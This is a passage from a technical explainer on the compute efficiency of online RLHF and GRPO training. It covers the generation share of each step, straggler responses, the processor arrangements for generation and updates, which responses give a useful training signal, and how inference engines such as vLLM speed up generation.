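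Finally, researchers don't all measure generation time the same way. *KV4-RL* (2026) includes reward scoring in its generation timer, whereas the survey times scoring separately, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. Generation's share of the time also changes within a run. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), it ranged from 58.0% to 71.4% over the first 20 steps of training a Qwen2.5-7B model. Iso and colleagues saw generation time rise sharply over roughly the first 100 steps as an untrained reasoner learned to write longer solutions. Something similar could happen in RLHF, since responses to everyday requests also grew longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs. If so, a measurement from the first few steps may understate generation's share later in the run.

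### When the update takes longer

Generation does not always take up most of the training time. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use external tools, such as programs that look up information, in multi-turn conversations. Updating the model took three to five times as long as generating responses. If those were the only two phases, generation would have taken between 17% and 25% of the total time.

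The paper gives two reasons. The model's outputs were much shorter than in mathematics. The researchers also split each conversation into one training example per step, so an example from late in a conversation has a long history and a short new response.

This favours generation because the history is already written, so the model can process it in parallel before it starts decoding, at about $2N$ operations per token. The update needs $6N$ for the same tokens, or up to $10N$ with the additional forward passes, which is three to five times as much. The match with the measured ratio may be partly a coincidence, since the calculation leaves out decoding. Inference software can also process a history once and reuse the result for every response in a GRPO group, while a standard update processes the history again for each response. That could help explain why update time grew much faster than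 generation time as the number of responses per prompt increased. The update already took longer than generation with four responses per prompt.

Using tools does not guarantee this outcome. ReTool, one of the algorithms that Chang and colleagues timed, also trains a model to use a tool over several turns, but generation took 65% of its step. Generation's share of the step seems to depend on how much text the model writes relative to how much it only reads. Ordinary RLHF on single requests, with short prompts and responses of several hundred tokens, is closer to the runs in the table. RLHF on long conversations with brief replies could be more like the tool-calling case.

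### How much time can a saving recover?

The generation share sets a ceiling on what any saving in generation can achieve. Suppose a step takes time $T$, of which a fraction $g$ is generation, and a new method removes a fraction $f$ of the generation time. The method saves $gfT$, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{T - gfT} = \frac{1}{1-gf}.$$

This is a form of Amdahl's law. Making generation $k$ times as fast removes a fraction $f = 1 - 1/k$ of generation time, so doubling the speed gives $f = 0.5$. If generation took no time, the overall speed-up would be $1/(1-g)$.

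| Generation share $g$ | Twice as fast ($f=0.5$) | Four times as fast ($f=0.75$) | Limit ($f=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (similar to the tool-calling runs) | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.718 (Chen and colleagues) | 1.56 | 2.17 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 10.00 |

The formula agrees well with actual runs. Iso and colleagues made generation 1.77 times as fast in a run where it took 66% of the step. The formula predicts an overall speed-up of 1.40, and they measured 1.41. Chen and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.27 to 1.56 from a method that avoids 30–50% of generation, which matches what the formula gives when generation takes 71.8% of the step.

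Faster generation therefore speeds up the whole step by a smaller factor. If generation takes 50% of the step, making it ten times as fast makes the step only 1.8 times as fast. Each saving also leaves less for the next one. If Chen and colleagues' generation time fell by half, its share of the step would drop from 71.8% to 56%. From there, even eliminating generation entirely would make the step only 2.3 times as fast.

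The formula assumes that generation and updates run one after the other and that the rest of the step takes the same amount of time. A method that generates fewer responses may save more time than the formula predicts, because the update may also be shorter if the policy trains on fewer responses.

It also covers only the time per step. For this reason, Gholipour and colleagues' survey recommends comparing methods by the cost of reaching a given quality, which includes the number of steps. If a method requires $m$ times as many steps, the speed-up for the whole run is

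$$\frac{1}{m(1-gf)}.$$

When generation takes 71.8% of training time, making it twice as fast saves no time if the policy then needs 56% more steps to reach the same quality. When generation takes half of training time, 33% more steps cancel the gain.

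## Why do more processors not solve the problem?

Sharing a batch of responses among more processors speeds up generation only up to a point. The responses can be generated at the same time because none depends on another, but three parts of online training must happen in sequence, however much hardware is available. The policy generates the tokens of each response in order. The update requires the whole batch, so it can't happen until the last response is finished. The next batch can't start until the update has changed the weights, or its responses would come from an outdated policy.

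The last two constraints apply to synchronous training, in which generation and updates take turns. Part of the waiting is a software convention. In the basic RLHF loop, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), scoring starts only when the whole batch is complete, and training starts only when every score is ready. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on-policy training doesn't require this. The weights must stay fixed while the policy is still generating responses, but processors with no responses left to generate could already compute the weight changes for the finished ones. The update itself still has to wait for the last response.

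### A batch takes as long as its longest response

Suppose the policy writes 512 responses whose lengths follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly short and a few are very long. The median is 1,000 tokens, and the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean length is then

$$1000 \times e^{0.8^2/2} \approx 1{,}380 \text{ tokens},$$

and on average one response in 512 exceeds

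$$1000 \times e^{0.8 \times 2.885} \approx 10{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

If the longest response is 10,000 tokens and every response has its own slot in some processor's batch, the average slot is busy for 1,380 of the 10,000 passes, or 14% of the time. Software that serves chatbot users avoids this by giving a free slot to the next request. A synchronous training step has a fixed batch, so once every response has started, there is nothing left to put in a free slot. About 43 responses are still running after 3,000 tokens and about 11 after 5,000, so the second half of the generation time is spent finishing those 11 late responses, called stragglers.

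At 5 ms per token, close to the limit calculated above for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the batch takes at least 50 seconds. The formula from the previous section, which includes the time to read the KV caches, gives these estimates:

| H100s, each with its own copy of the model | Responses per copy | Time for the batch | Share of that time the average H100 has something to write | Total processor time, including idle time |
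|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 54 s | 67% | 7 minutes |
| 64 | 8 | 50 s | 35% | 54 minutes |
| 512 | 1 | 50 s | 14% | 7 hours |

Using 64 times as many processors saves four seconds. The steps must also run one after another, so in a run of 1,500 steps, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, generation would take at least 21 hours with any number of copies.

Slides on *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, describe a critical number of processors beyond which generation no longer uses them fully. When the batch size is fixed, adding processors leaves each one with fewer responses. An H100 needs about 300 responses to keep its cores busy, so a batch of 512 is too small for two H100s.

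Gholipour and colleagues tested the effect of extra processors on real hardware. They start from a simple bound:

$$T_{\text{generation}} \;\ge\; \max\big(\text{average work per copy},\; \text{time to write the longest response}\big).$$

More copies reduce the first term but not the second, which was larger in every workload tested. Generation usually finished within 1% of the bound. Doubling the copies of a 14-billion-parameter model from four to eight cut generation time only from 90.0 to 86.2 seconds, while the share of idle processor time rose from 17% to 37%. Poor distribution of the work was not the cause, since a scheduler that knew the length of every response in advance saved only 0.2 seconds with four copies.

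Adding processors can shorten the time to write the longest response somewhat, because each pass is faster when fewer responses share a processor. On the Huawei processors in these experiments, a response in a batch of 256 grew at half the speed of one running alone. Spreading out a batch of that size could therefore halve the wait at best, and more copies of the model don't help once the longest response is running alone.

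Faster processors help, but they don't remove the imbalance. Jacob and colleagues trained a model to write database queries, using either four Nvidia L40S processors or eight of the much faster H200s. With the H200s, 99% of the responses finished within 36 seconds instead of 99, and the last one finished in 157 seconds instead of 432. On both systems, the last response took 4.4 times as long as the 99th percentile.

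### Can several processors write one response?

Tensor parallelism lets several processors work on the same token. Each processor holds a slice of every layer's weights and reads only that slice, so eight processors read the weights in an eighth of the time. But each slice yields only part of a layer's result, so the processors must exchange and combine their parts before the next layer can start. This exchange happens many times per token and doesn't get faster as the slices shrink.

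In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia A40s. For a single response, splitting the model over eight processors instead of two cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 ms, a 1.6-fold speedup with four times the hardware. With 128 responses, the same change raised the time per token from 24.4 to 30.9 ms, because the added communication took more time than the split saved.

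A similar gain in the lognormal example would shorten the 50 seconds to about 31. That is worth having, but the best arrangement for the last few responses is a poor one for the full batch, and changing over partway through takes time. (A later section covers scheduling methods that do this, along with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together.)

### How uneven are real responses?

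Measurements from real training runs are often more extreme than the example. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 512 responses from a reasoning model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Of these, 80% ended within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run up to the limit. *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest response from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, in a production dataset was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile, compared with about 2.7 times in the lognormal example.

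Researchers measure the lost time in several ways. *BubbleSpec* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes idle processors from those still generating responses, but too few to work efficiently. The table also includes a figure from *Seer* (2025), a system for synchronous training.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Processor time with nothing to write, 14-billion-parameter model | 17–33% of generation |
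| | The same, 32-billion-parameter model | 57% of generation |
| Jacob and colleagues | Processor time with nothing to write | 13–30% of the whole step |
| | Further loss from small batches | 3–10% of the whole step |
| *BubbleSpec* | Both kinds of loss, long responses | Over 60% of generation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Idle share in ordinary synchronous training | 74% |
| *Seer* | Time spent on the long tail of responses | Up to nearly 50% of generation |
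| *BatchGen* | Time with at most 8 of 256 responses running | 30–80% of generation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time with one response running | 46–82% of generation |

Much of the spread in the figures comes from differing definitions. For the same batch in the lognormal example with eight processors, the processors have no responses to generate 33% of the time, at most eight responses are running 44% of the time, and 86% of slot time is empty.

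Zhao and colleagues' figure does not seem to fit their length data. About 2.2% of their responses passed 16,000 tokens, an average of 2.8 in a batch of 128. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, two or three responses would usually reach it together, so there would be little time when only one was still running. They may have counted the responses on each copy of the model rather than in the whole batch.

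### Is chat-length RLHF different?

Most of these figures come from reasoning tasks. The stragglers in *BatchGen* were each more than 40,000 tokens long. RLHF on everyday requests often limits responses to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so waiting for the last response takes seconds instead of minutes.

Shorter responses do not necessarily reduce the idle share, which depends on how much the lengths vary relative to one another. If every response in the example were a quarter as long, the slots would still be busy 14% of the time. Gholipour and colleagues replayed response lengths from a log of real requests to an AI service, with a median of 101 tokens and a 99th percentile of 1,116. Processors were idle for 31% of generation. On the much longer AMC12 mathematics solutions, they were idle for only 17%, because of the length limit.

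A developer's log, posted in March 2025 in the forum thread *RL Training with vLLM Rollout*, has the same pattern. The software divided 8,192 prompts among 20 copies of the model and redistributed the unfinished responses about every 1,000 tokens. Each copy began with 410 responses and had 20 left after the first round, three after the second and one after the third. By then, redistribution helped little because no copy had many responses left to move.

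A length limit makes the biggest difference. In a chat-like version of the example, with a median of 250 tokens, the same relative spread and a limit of 1,024, about 4% of responses reach the limit and the batch takes about 5 seconds. The slots are still busy only 32% of the time, but the batch no longer has to wait for extremely long responses.

With short responses, other costs matter more. When several copies of the model answer the same prompt, each must process it separately, so spreading a GRPO group over more processors increases the repeated work. Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *RLHFless*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, with four responses per prompt. Repeated processing of the same text took about 22% of the total processor time.

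### Lengths change during training

Response lengths at the start of a run are also a poor guide to lengths at the end. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied three settings and found that responses grew longer, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, and again mainly because the reward models favoured length. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. Wei and colleagues saw average lengths trend both upward and downward across several algorithms and models. The number of processors that suits the first hundred steps may therefore be too high or too low later.

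In the chat-like example, suppose the median response length doubles from 250 to 500 tokens during training. The slots are then busy 55% of the time instead of 32%, but the share of responses that reach the limit rises from 4% to 19%, so the reward model scores many answers that stop mid-sentence. Raising the limit would fix that, but more slots would again sit idle while the longest responses finish.

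### Why not make the batch bigger?

If the processors have spare capacity, developers could generate more responses per step and take fewer steps. Generation time grows slowly with batch size. Doubling the batch in the original example to 1,024 responses raises the expected length of the longest response from 10,000 to about 11,900 tokens, so generating twice as much text takes roughly 19% longer if there are enough processors.

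Larger batches speed up generation, but they shorten training only if the policy still learns enough from each response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a fixed set of processors in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* In a PPO run, quadrupling the batch size made generation 2.29 times as fast. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. From 512 to 8,192 responses per update, the policy learned about equally well from a given number of responses, and larger batches cut the time to a target score by up to 29%. Beyond that range, this no longer held, and a batch 16 times the baseline size took longer than the baseline to reach the target.

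Adjusting the learning rate turned out to be essential. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more responses to reach the same score, and the run took longer despite faster generation. Their software also let generation run ahead of the updates, so strictly synchronous training may gain less. They didn't test a reward model trained on human preferences, for which the safe range of batch sizes could be different.

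Developers can use more processors by making batches larger, which is probably the simplest way, but only within limits they have to find for each task.

### Generation and updates suit different arrangements

Even without stragglers, the same processors would have to do two different jobs. Generation works best with many copies of the model, each on as few processors as possible, because communication between processors slows down large batches. An update needs far more memory per copy. By the estimate in the previous section, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB for generation and about 86 GB for training, so developers spread each training copy over more processors. In one of Jacob and colleagues' runs, eight H200s held eight copies during generation and four copies, each split over two processors, during the update.

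Generation and training also use different software. Inference engines such as vLLM manage KV caches and changing batches, while training libraries such as Megatron-LM manage gradients and optimizer states. If both jobs share the processors, each step must clear one program's data from memory, load the other's and rearrange the weights. Jacob and colleagues found that this switching took 0.2–3.6% of processor time, much less than the time lost to stragglers.

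Using separate groups of processors for training and generation avoids the rearranging, but the weights must then be moved between the groups, and each group may have to wait for the other. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter policy, for which the training group must send 140 GB of weights to the generation group at every step. In an earlier system, this transfer took up to 36.4% of the step's time. In strictly synchronous training, each group is also idle while the other works, so with two groups of equal size, half the processors are always idle, whichever phase takes longer. Letting both groups work at once removes this wait, but the policy then trains on older responses, a trade-off that a later section examines.

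This alternation can waste a lot of hardware. *PipelineRL* (2025) compares 128 H100s that take turns between generation and training with a setup in which 44 of the 128 only generate, receiving new prompts as they finish old ones. During their generation phase, the 128 processors produce only 8% more tokens per unit of time than the 44. The 8% is calculated from an assumed distribution of response lengths, not measured.

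### The other models in PPO

PPO makes the arrangement harder because it normally involves four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. The last three can run in parallel because none uses the others' output, but all of them need the policy's responses. Afterwards, the policy and the value model both learn from the results.

Sheng and colleagues explain that the reward and reference models need memory only for their weights, while the policy and the value model also need it for gradients and optimizer records. If all four have 8 billion parameters, they take about

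$$2 \times 86 + 2 \times 16 = 204 \text{ GB},$$

which fills most of three H100s before any KV caches. GRPO has no value model and needs about 118 GB. Some developers use larger models alongside a small policy; Sheng and colleagues mention a 7-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter reward and value models.

Keeping all four models on the same processors leaves less memory for KV caches, so fewer responses fit in a batch, unless the software moves the unused models out of that memory during generation. Wei and colleagues warn that sharing can also exhaust the memory. Putting the models on separate processors frees memory and lets some of them run in parallel, but most then sit idle while the policy generates responses. In one arrangement that Sheng and colleagues describe, the policy and the value model train at the same time on separate processors. Those processors are idle for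 a third of the time, during the other stages.

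## Why do some responses teach the model more than others?

Two responses of the same length take the same amount of compute to generate, but the policy may learn a lot from one and nothing from the other. A response's quality is how good an answer it is, which the reward model's score is meant to measure. Its usefulness is how much training on it improves the next version of the policy. An excellent response can be useless if the policy already writes answers like it almost every time, while training on a bad one can help by showing the policy what to avoid.

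### Learning from bad responses

Suppose the policy explains twice why the sky is blue, and both explanations are clear and score 1.8, so online DPO has no preference to learn from. If the second explanation had digressed into the physics of scattering and scored 0.3, the average quality would have been lower, but online DPO could have trained the policy to prefer the first explanation.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with the number of bold headings in a model's answers. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings on average. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Both answers in each pair had fewer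 headings than the model already used, but the model learned the direction of the difference between them and far exceeded the number in either. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

The effect on general quality is much smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when they trained the model with the preferences reversed.

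The quality of the preferred response still matters. Geng and colleagues found that the preferred response should not be much worse than what the policy already writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* adds that the DPO loss has no term that directly raises the probability of excellent responses missing from the preference pairs.

Training on bad responses helps in PPO too. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated several responses to each programming problem and trained on only the highest-scoring one. The resulting policy solved 16.8% of a set of LeetCode contest problems, up from 15.2% before PPO. A policy trained on all the responses solved 29.8%.

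### Groups with no signal

GRPO learns from differences within a group. Suppose a checker marks each response right or wrong, and the policy answers a particular prompt correctly with probability $p$. All $G$ responses are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the probability that they all score alike is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Every advantage is then zero, and only the KL penalty can still change the weights.

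| Success probability | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a success rate of 99%, the policy has to write about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, to get one group it can learn from.

Groups with mixed results differ in usefulness as well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, GRPO's update, before clipping and the KL penalty, is

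$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average weight change that would make the correct responses more probable, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the same for the incorrect ones. The fraction is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight, it is 0.50 when four responses are correct and 0.33 when only one is. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation square this factor, giving 0.25 and 0.11, so they learn relatively less from rare successes.

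Groups without signal are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups would have no signal with groups of eight, and 17% still would with groups of 64, mainly because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports an actual training run on the MATH dataset, also with groups of eight, in which 59% of the groups had no signal. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late, probably because the policy had mastered more of the problems.

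The average success rate predicts this waste poorly. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the grade-school problems in GSM8K with groups of four. The model's average success rate was about 25%, for which the formula predicts that 32% of groups have no signal, but the actual share was 69%. The formula applies to each prompt's own success rate, and most prompts were either very easy or very hard for the model. For example, if a policy solved half of its prompts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average would be 50%, but 85% of its groups of eight would have no signal.

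These groups are useless only to an algorithm that compares responses within a group. Nie and colleagues also tried giving every correct response an advantage of 1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the other responses. With groups of four, this raised accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, while the usual within-group comparison reached only 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. The starting accuracy is strangely low, given that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 58% in Li's experiments, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format the checker requires.

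### Small differences in reward

A reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare. A more common problem in RLHF is score differences too small to be meaningful.

Dividing by the standard deviation can hide this. Earlier, four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 had advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 give the same advantages, so GRPO gives both groups equal weight. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer the best response to the worst 88% of the time in the first group and only 51% in the second. Without the division, the advantages in the second group would be 50 times smaller than in the first.

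A small gap between two responses' scores may come from the reward model's errors rather than a real difference in quality. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward model then ranks two responses correctly 99% of the time if one is truly a point better, but only 59% of the time if it is 0.1 points better.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores should speed up learning when the scores are similar, but it amplifies scoring errors as well as real differences.

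### Are some scores more reliable than others?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published a filtering method that was an early attempt to deal with unreliable reward scores. They had a model write 10 responses to each of 164 programming problems and compared the reward scores with the results of running the code. High and low scores predicted correctness more consistently than middling ones, so they generated several responses per prompt and trained the model with PPO mostly on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table reports fit as $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line through the reward scores predicts correctness; 1 is a perfect fit.

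| Responses used for training | Fit ($R^2$) | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| Best and a random other | 0.922 | 82.9 | 33.0 |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8 | 16.8 |

More reliable scores may not fully explain why filtering helped. The best responses all have similar scores, which lowers $R^2$ even if each score is as accurate as before. Choosing a random second response also worked better on LeetCode than choosing the worst, despite a lower $R^2$. On a set of mathematics problems, filtering raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% even when an answer checker replaced the reward model, which left no middling scores to remove. But that comparison was with ordinary PPO, so part of the gain could come from drawing several responses per prompt.

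Later work on DPO supports using well-separated responses, but not the most extreme ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and built 21 datasets from pairs at different points in the reward distribution. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%. Pairing the same response with one that was one standard deviation above the mean gave 34.6%. The usual method, which pairs the best response with the worst, scored about three points lower than the first pairing and did not improve reliably as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200. The worst of 200 responses is probably a failure that the policy seldom produces, so learning to avoid it changes little.

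Developers now apply similar filters. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes one that keeps a helpfulness pair only if a judge model scored the better response above 6 and the worse one at least two points lower.

### Which pairs does DPO learn from?

The DPO loss has a weighting of its own, which depends on what the policy has already learned. Write $u$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid, so that $L = -\log\sigma(u)$. If $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the chosen and rejected responses, and $\ell_c^{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_r^{\text{ref}}$ are the reference model's, then

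$$u = \beta\,\big[(\ell_c - \ell_c^{\text{ref}}) - (\ell_r - \ell_r^{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's two log-probabilities change with the weights. The direction that lowers the loss is therefore

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_c - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_r\big].$$

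The bracket makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ determines how strongly. This factor is 0.5 when the policy still equals the reference model, but falls to 0.12 at $u=2$ and 0.02 at $u=4$, so a pair contributes almost nothing to the update once the policy has clearly learned to favour the chosen response.

With $\beta=0.1$ and two responses of 200 tokens, $u$ reaches 2 when each token of the chosen response has become only about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less probable. "Ordering correctly" means relative to the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, even if the model already greatly prefers the chosen response.

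Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* and found that removing the weight could make the model's output degenerate. But the weight can also amplify labelling errors. If the policy has reached $u=2$ on the true preference and a scoring error swaps the labels, $u$ becomes −2 and the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the mislabelled pair counts more than seven times as much as the correct one would have. DPO also ignores the size of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.02 counts as much as a gap of 2. Lambert describes variants that address each problem. Conservative DPO assumes that some fraction of the labels is wrong, and REBEL includes the reward gap in the loss.

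### Near-duplicates and length

The bracket in the DPO gradient is also why near-duplicate responses are often a waste. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if two responses begin with the same 150 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly and the policy learns only from what comes after. This can help if the responses differ in one crucial place, such as a wrong digit in a calculation. If they paraphrase the same answer, the reward gap between them is likely to be mostly noise.

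In GRPO, near-duplicate responses reduce the effective size of a group. If eight responses consist of four pairs of near-copies that score alike, the probability of no signal at $p=0.5$ is 12.5%, as for a group of four, instead of 0.8%. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity, so that responses can receive different scores even when all are correct or all are wrong. The policy also learns to vary its answers, which suits subjective questions better than questions with a single right answer.

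A response's length changes how much the policy learns from each token. The GRPO objective given earlier divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a bad 1,000-token response gets only a tenth of the weight of a token in an equally bad 100-token response. Training therefore discourages bad answers less when they are long. Some later versions of GRPO remove this division. DPO sums the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so a given change per token moves $u$ further for long responses.

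Some developers also filter pairs by length to counter judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes discarding pairs in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The filter probably also removes some pairs in which the longer answer was better because it was more thorough.

### Do more responses per prompt help?

A larger group is more likely to provide a training signal, and it gives a better estimate of the average reward. The error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the group size, so going from 4 to 16 responses halves the error but requires generating four times as much text.

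In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model by PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from 1 to 4. Going from 4 to 16 raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.7 points with a small reward model and by 0.1 with a larger one. In similar runs with GRPO, the gains were 1.1 and 0.3. The team kept the number of updates fixed, so these small gains required four times as many responses in total. On AlignBench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, performance dropped markedly at 16. Hou and colleagues recommended four or eight responses and suspected that reward model errors limited the benefit of more.

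More recent work suggests that the best number of responses per prompt depends on the total budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared runs that rewarded correct answers and generated the same total number of responses, but varied the number per prompt from 8 to 2,048. With a small budget, generating few responses per prompt and making more updates worked better. As the budget grew, the best number per prompt on easier problems rose to about 512 and then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to interference, in which learning one problem makes the policy worse at another. Generating more responses per prompt spreads the improvement more evenly across problems.

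Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size levelled off earlier on hard problems, although Bay and Yearick's formula would seem to call for larger groups on them. By that formula, a group of eight gives on average 93% of the update that a very large group would give if the policy solves the problem half the time, but only 54% if it solves it 5% of the time. The formula considers one prompt in isolation, whereas a training run can also use its compute for more updates. Many of the hard problems in Cheng and colleagues' study gave little or no signal even with large groups, so it was better to make more updates on the ones the policy could sometimes solve.

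Smaller studies also differ on where adding responses stops helping. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), going from 5 to 8 responses added 1.0 point, while going from 8 to 16 added only 0.2. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model as a judge for part of the reward, a setup closer to RLHF. On one of its two tasks, the score was 0.18 with 16 responses, 0.65 with 64 and 0.55 with 128. In programming experiments reported in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), 512 responses gave the best peak score, but generation was impractically slow and training eventually collapsed.

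The benefit of generating more responses per problem also depends on what developers measure. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that going from 4 to 16 responses, with the number of updates fixed, raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by only 0.37 points. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 1.93 points, probably because larger groups more often contain a rare correct answer to a hard problem.

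## How can generation be sped up while the responses stay fresh?

Developers can speed up generation without generating fewer responses or training on much older ones. Some methods leave the distribution of the training data unchanged, because they still sample each response with the probability the current policy assigns to it and use the same mix of responses in each update. Others save more time by changing which responses are used in an update.

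### Inference engines and shared processors

The simplest step is to use an inference engine built for fast generation, such as vLLM. Basic generation software reserves KV-cache memory for the longest response allowed, because the response's length isn't known in advance. Engines such as vLLM use a paged cache, which allocates memory in small blocks as each response grows. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the remaining waste at under 4%. In the earlier example of an H100 with 64 GB free and a limit of 2,048 tokens, reserving the full length leaves room for 238 responses. If the responses average 512 tokens, paging makes room for about 915.

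Engines also use continuous batching, which starts the next waiting response as soon as another one ends. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* lists two further features of vLLM: prefix caching, which processes a shared prompt once for a whole group, and CUDA graphs, which reduce the delay in launching each computation.

OpenRLHF is an open-source training framework built around the vLLM engine. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it completed a PPO run on 1,024 prompts in 237 seconds, compared with 855 for DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier framework. A GRPO run on grade-school mathematics took 1,657 seconds, compared with 5,189 using the training library TRL. These tests compared whole frameworks, so the engine may not account for all of the difference. OpenRLHF had a much smaller advantage over verl, the open-source version of HybridFlow, which also uses a dedicated engine. Hu and colleagues give average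 speed-ups of 1.22 to 1.68 times, but the step times they report amount to speed-ups of only 1.15 to 1.39 times.

An inference engine samples from the same policy that is being trained, so in principle the data are unchanged. In practice, the engine and the training library round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. BubbleSpec (Xu et al.) cites studies in which such mismatches made training unstable. Low-precision generation makes the mismatch larger.

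The engine and the training library can also take turns on the same processors, which has no effect on the training data. OpenRLHF recommends this time-sharing wherever memory permits, because separate groups of processors sit idle some of the time. vLLM publishes example code in which the training program passes the engine the new weights' location in the processor's memory, so the weights don't have to be sent over a network.

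### Starting the update early

Developers who do use separate groups can reduce the waiting by letting the training processors start on the first responses to finish. In *Periodic Asynchrony*, Lu and Luo (2025) put finished responses in a queue. The training processors compute each response's contribution to the weight change as it arrives, but change the weights only after processing the whole batch. The generating processors then receive the new weights and start the next batch.

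The update is the same as in synchronous training because the gradient for a batch is an average,

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla J_i,$$

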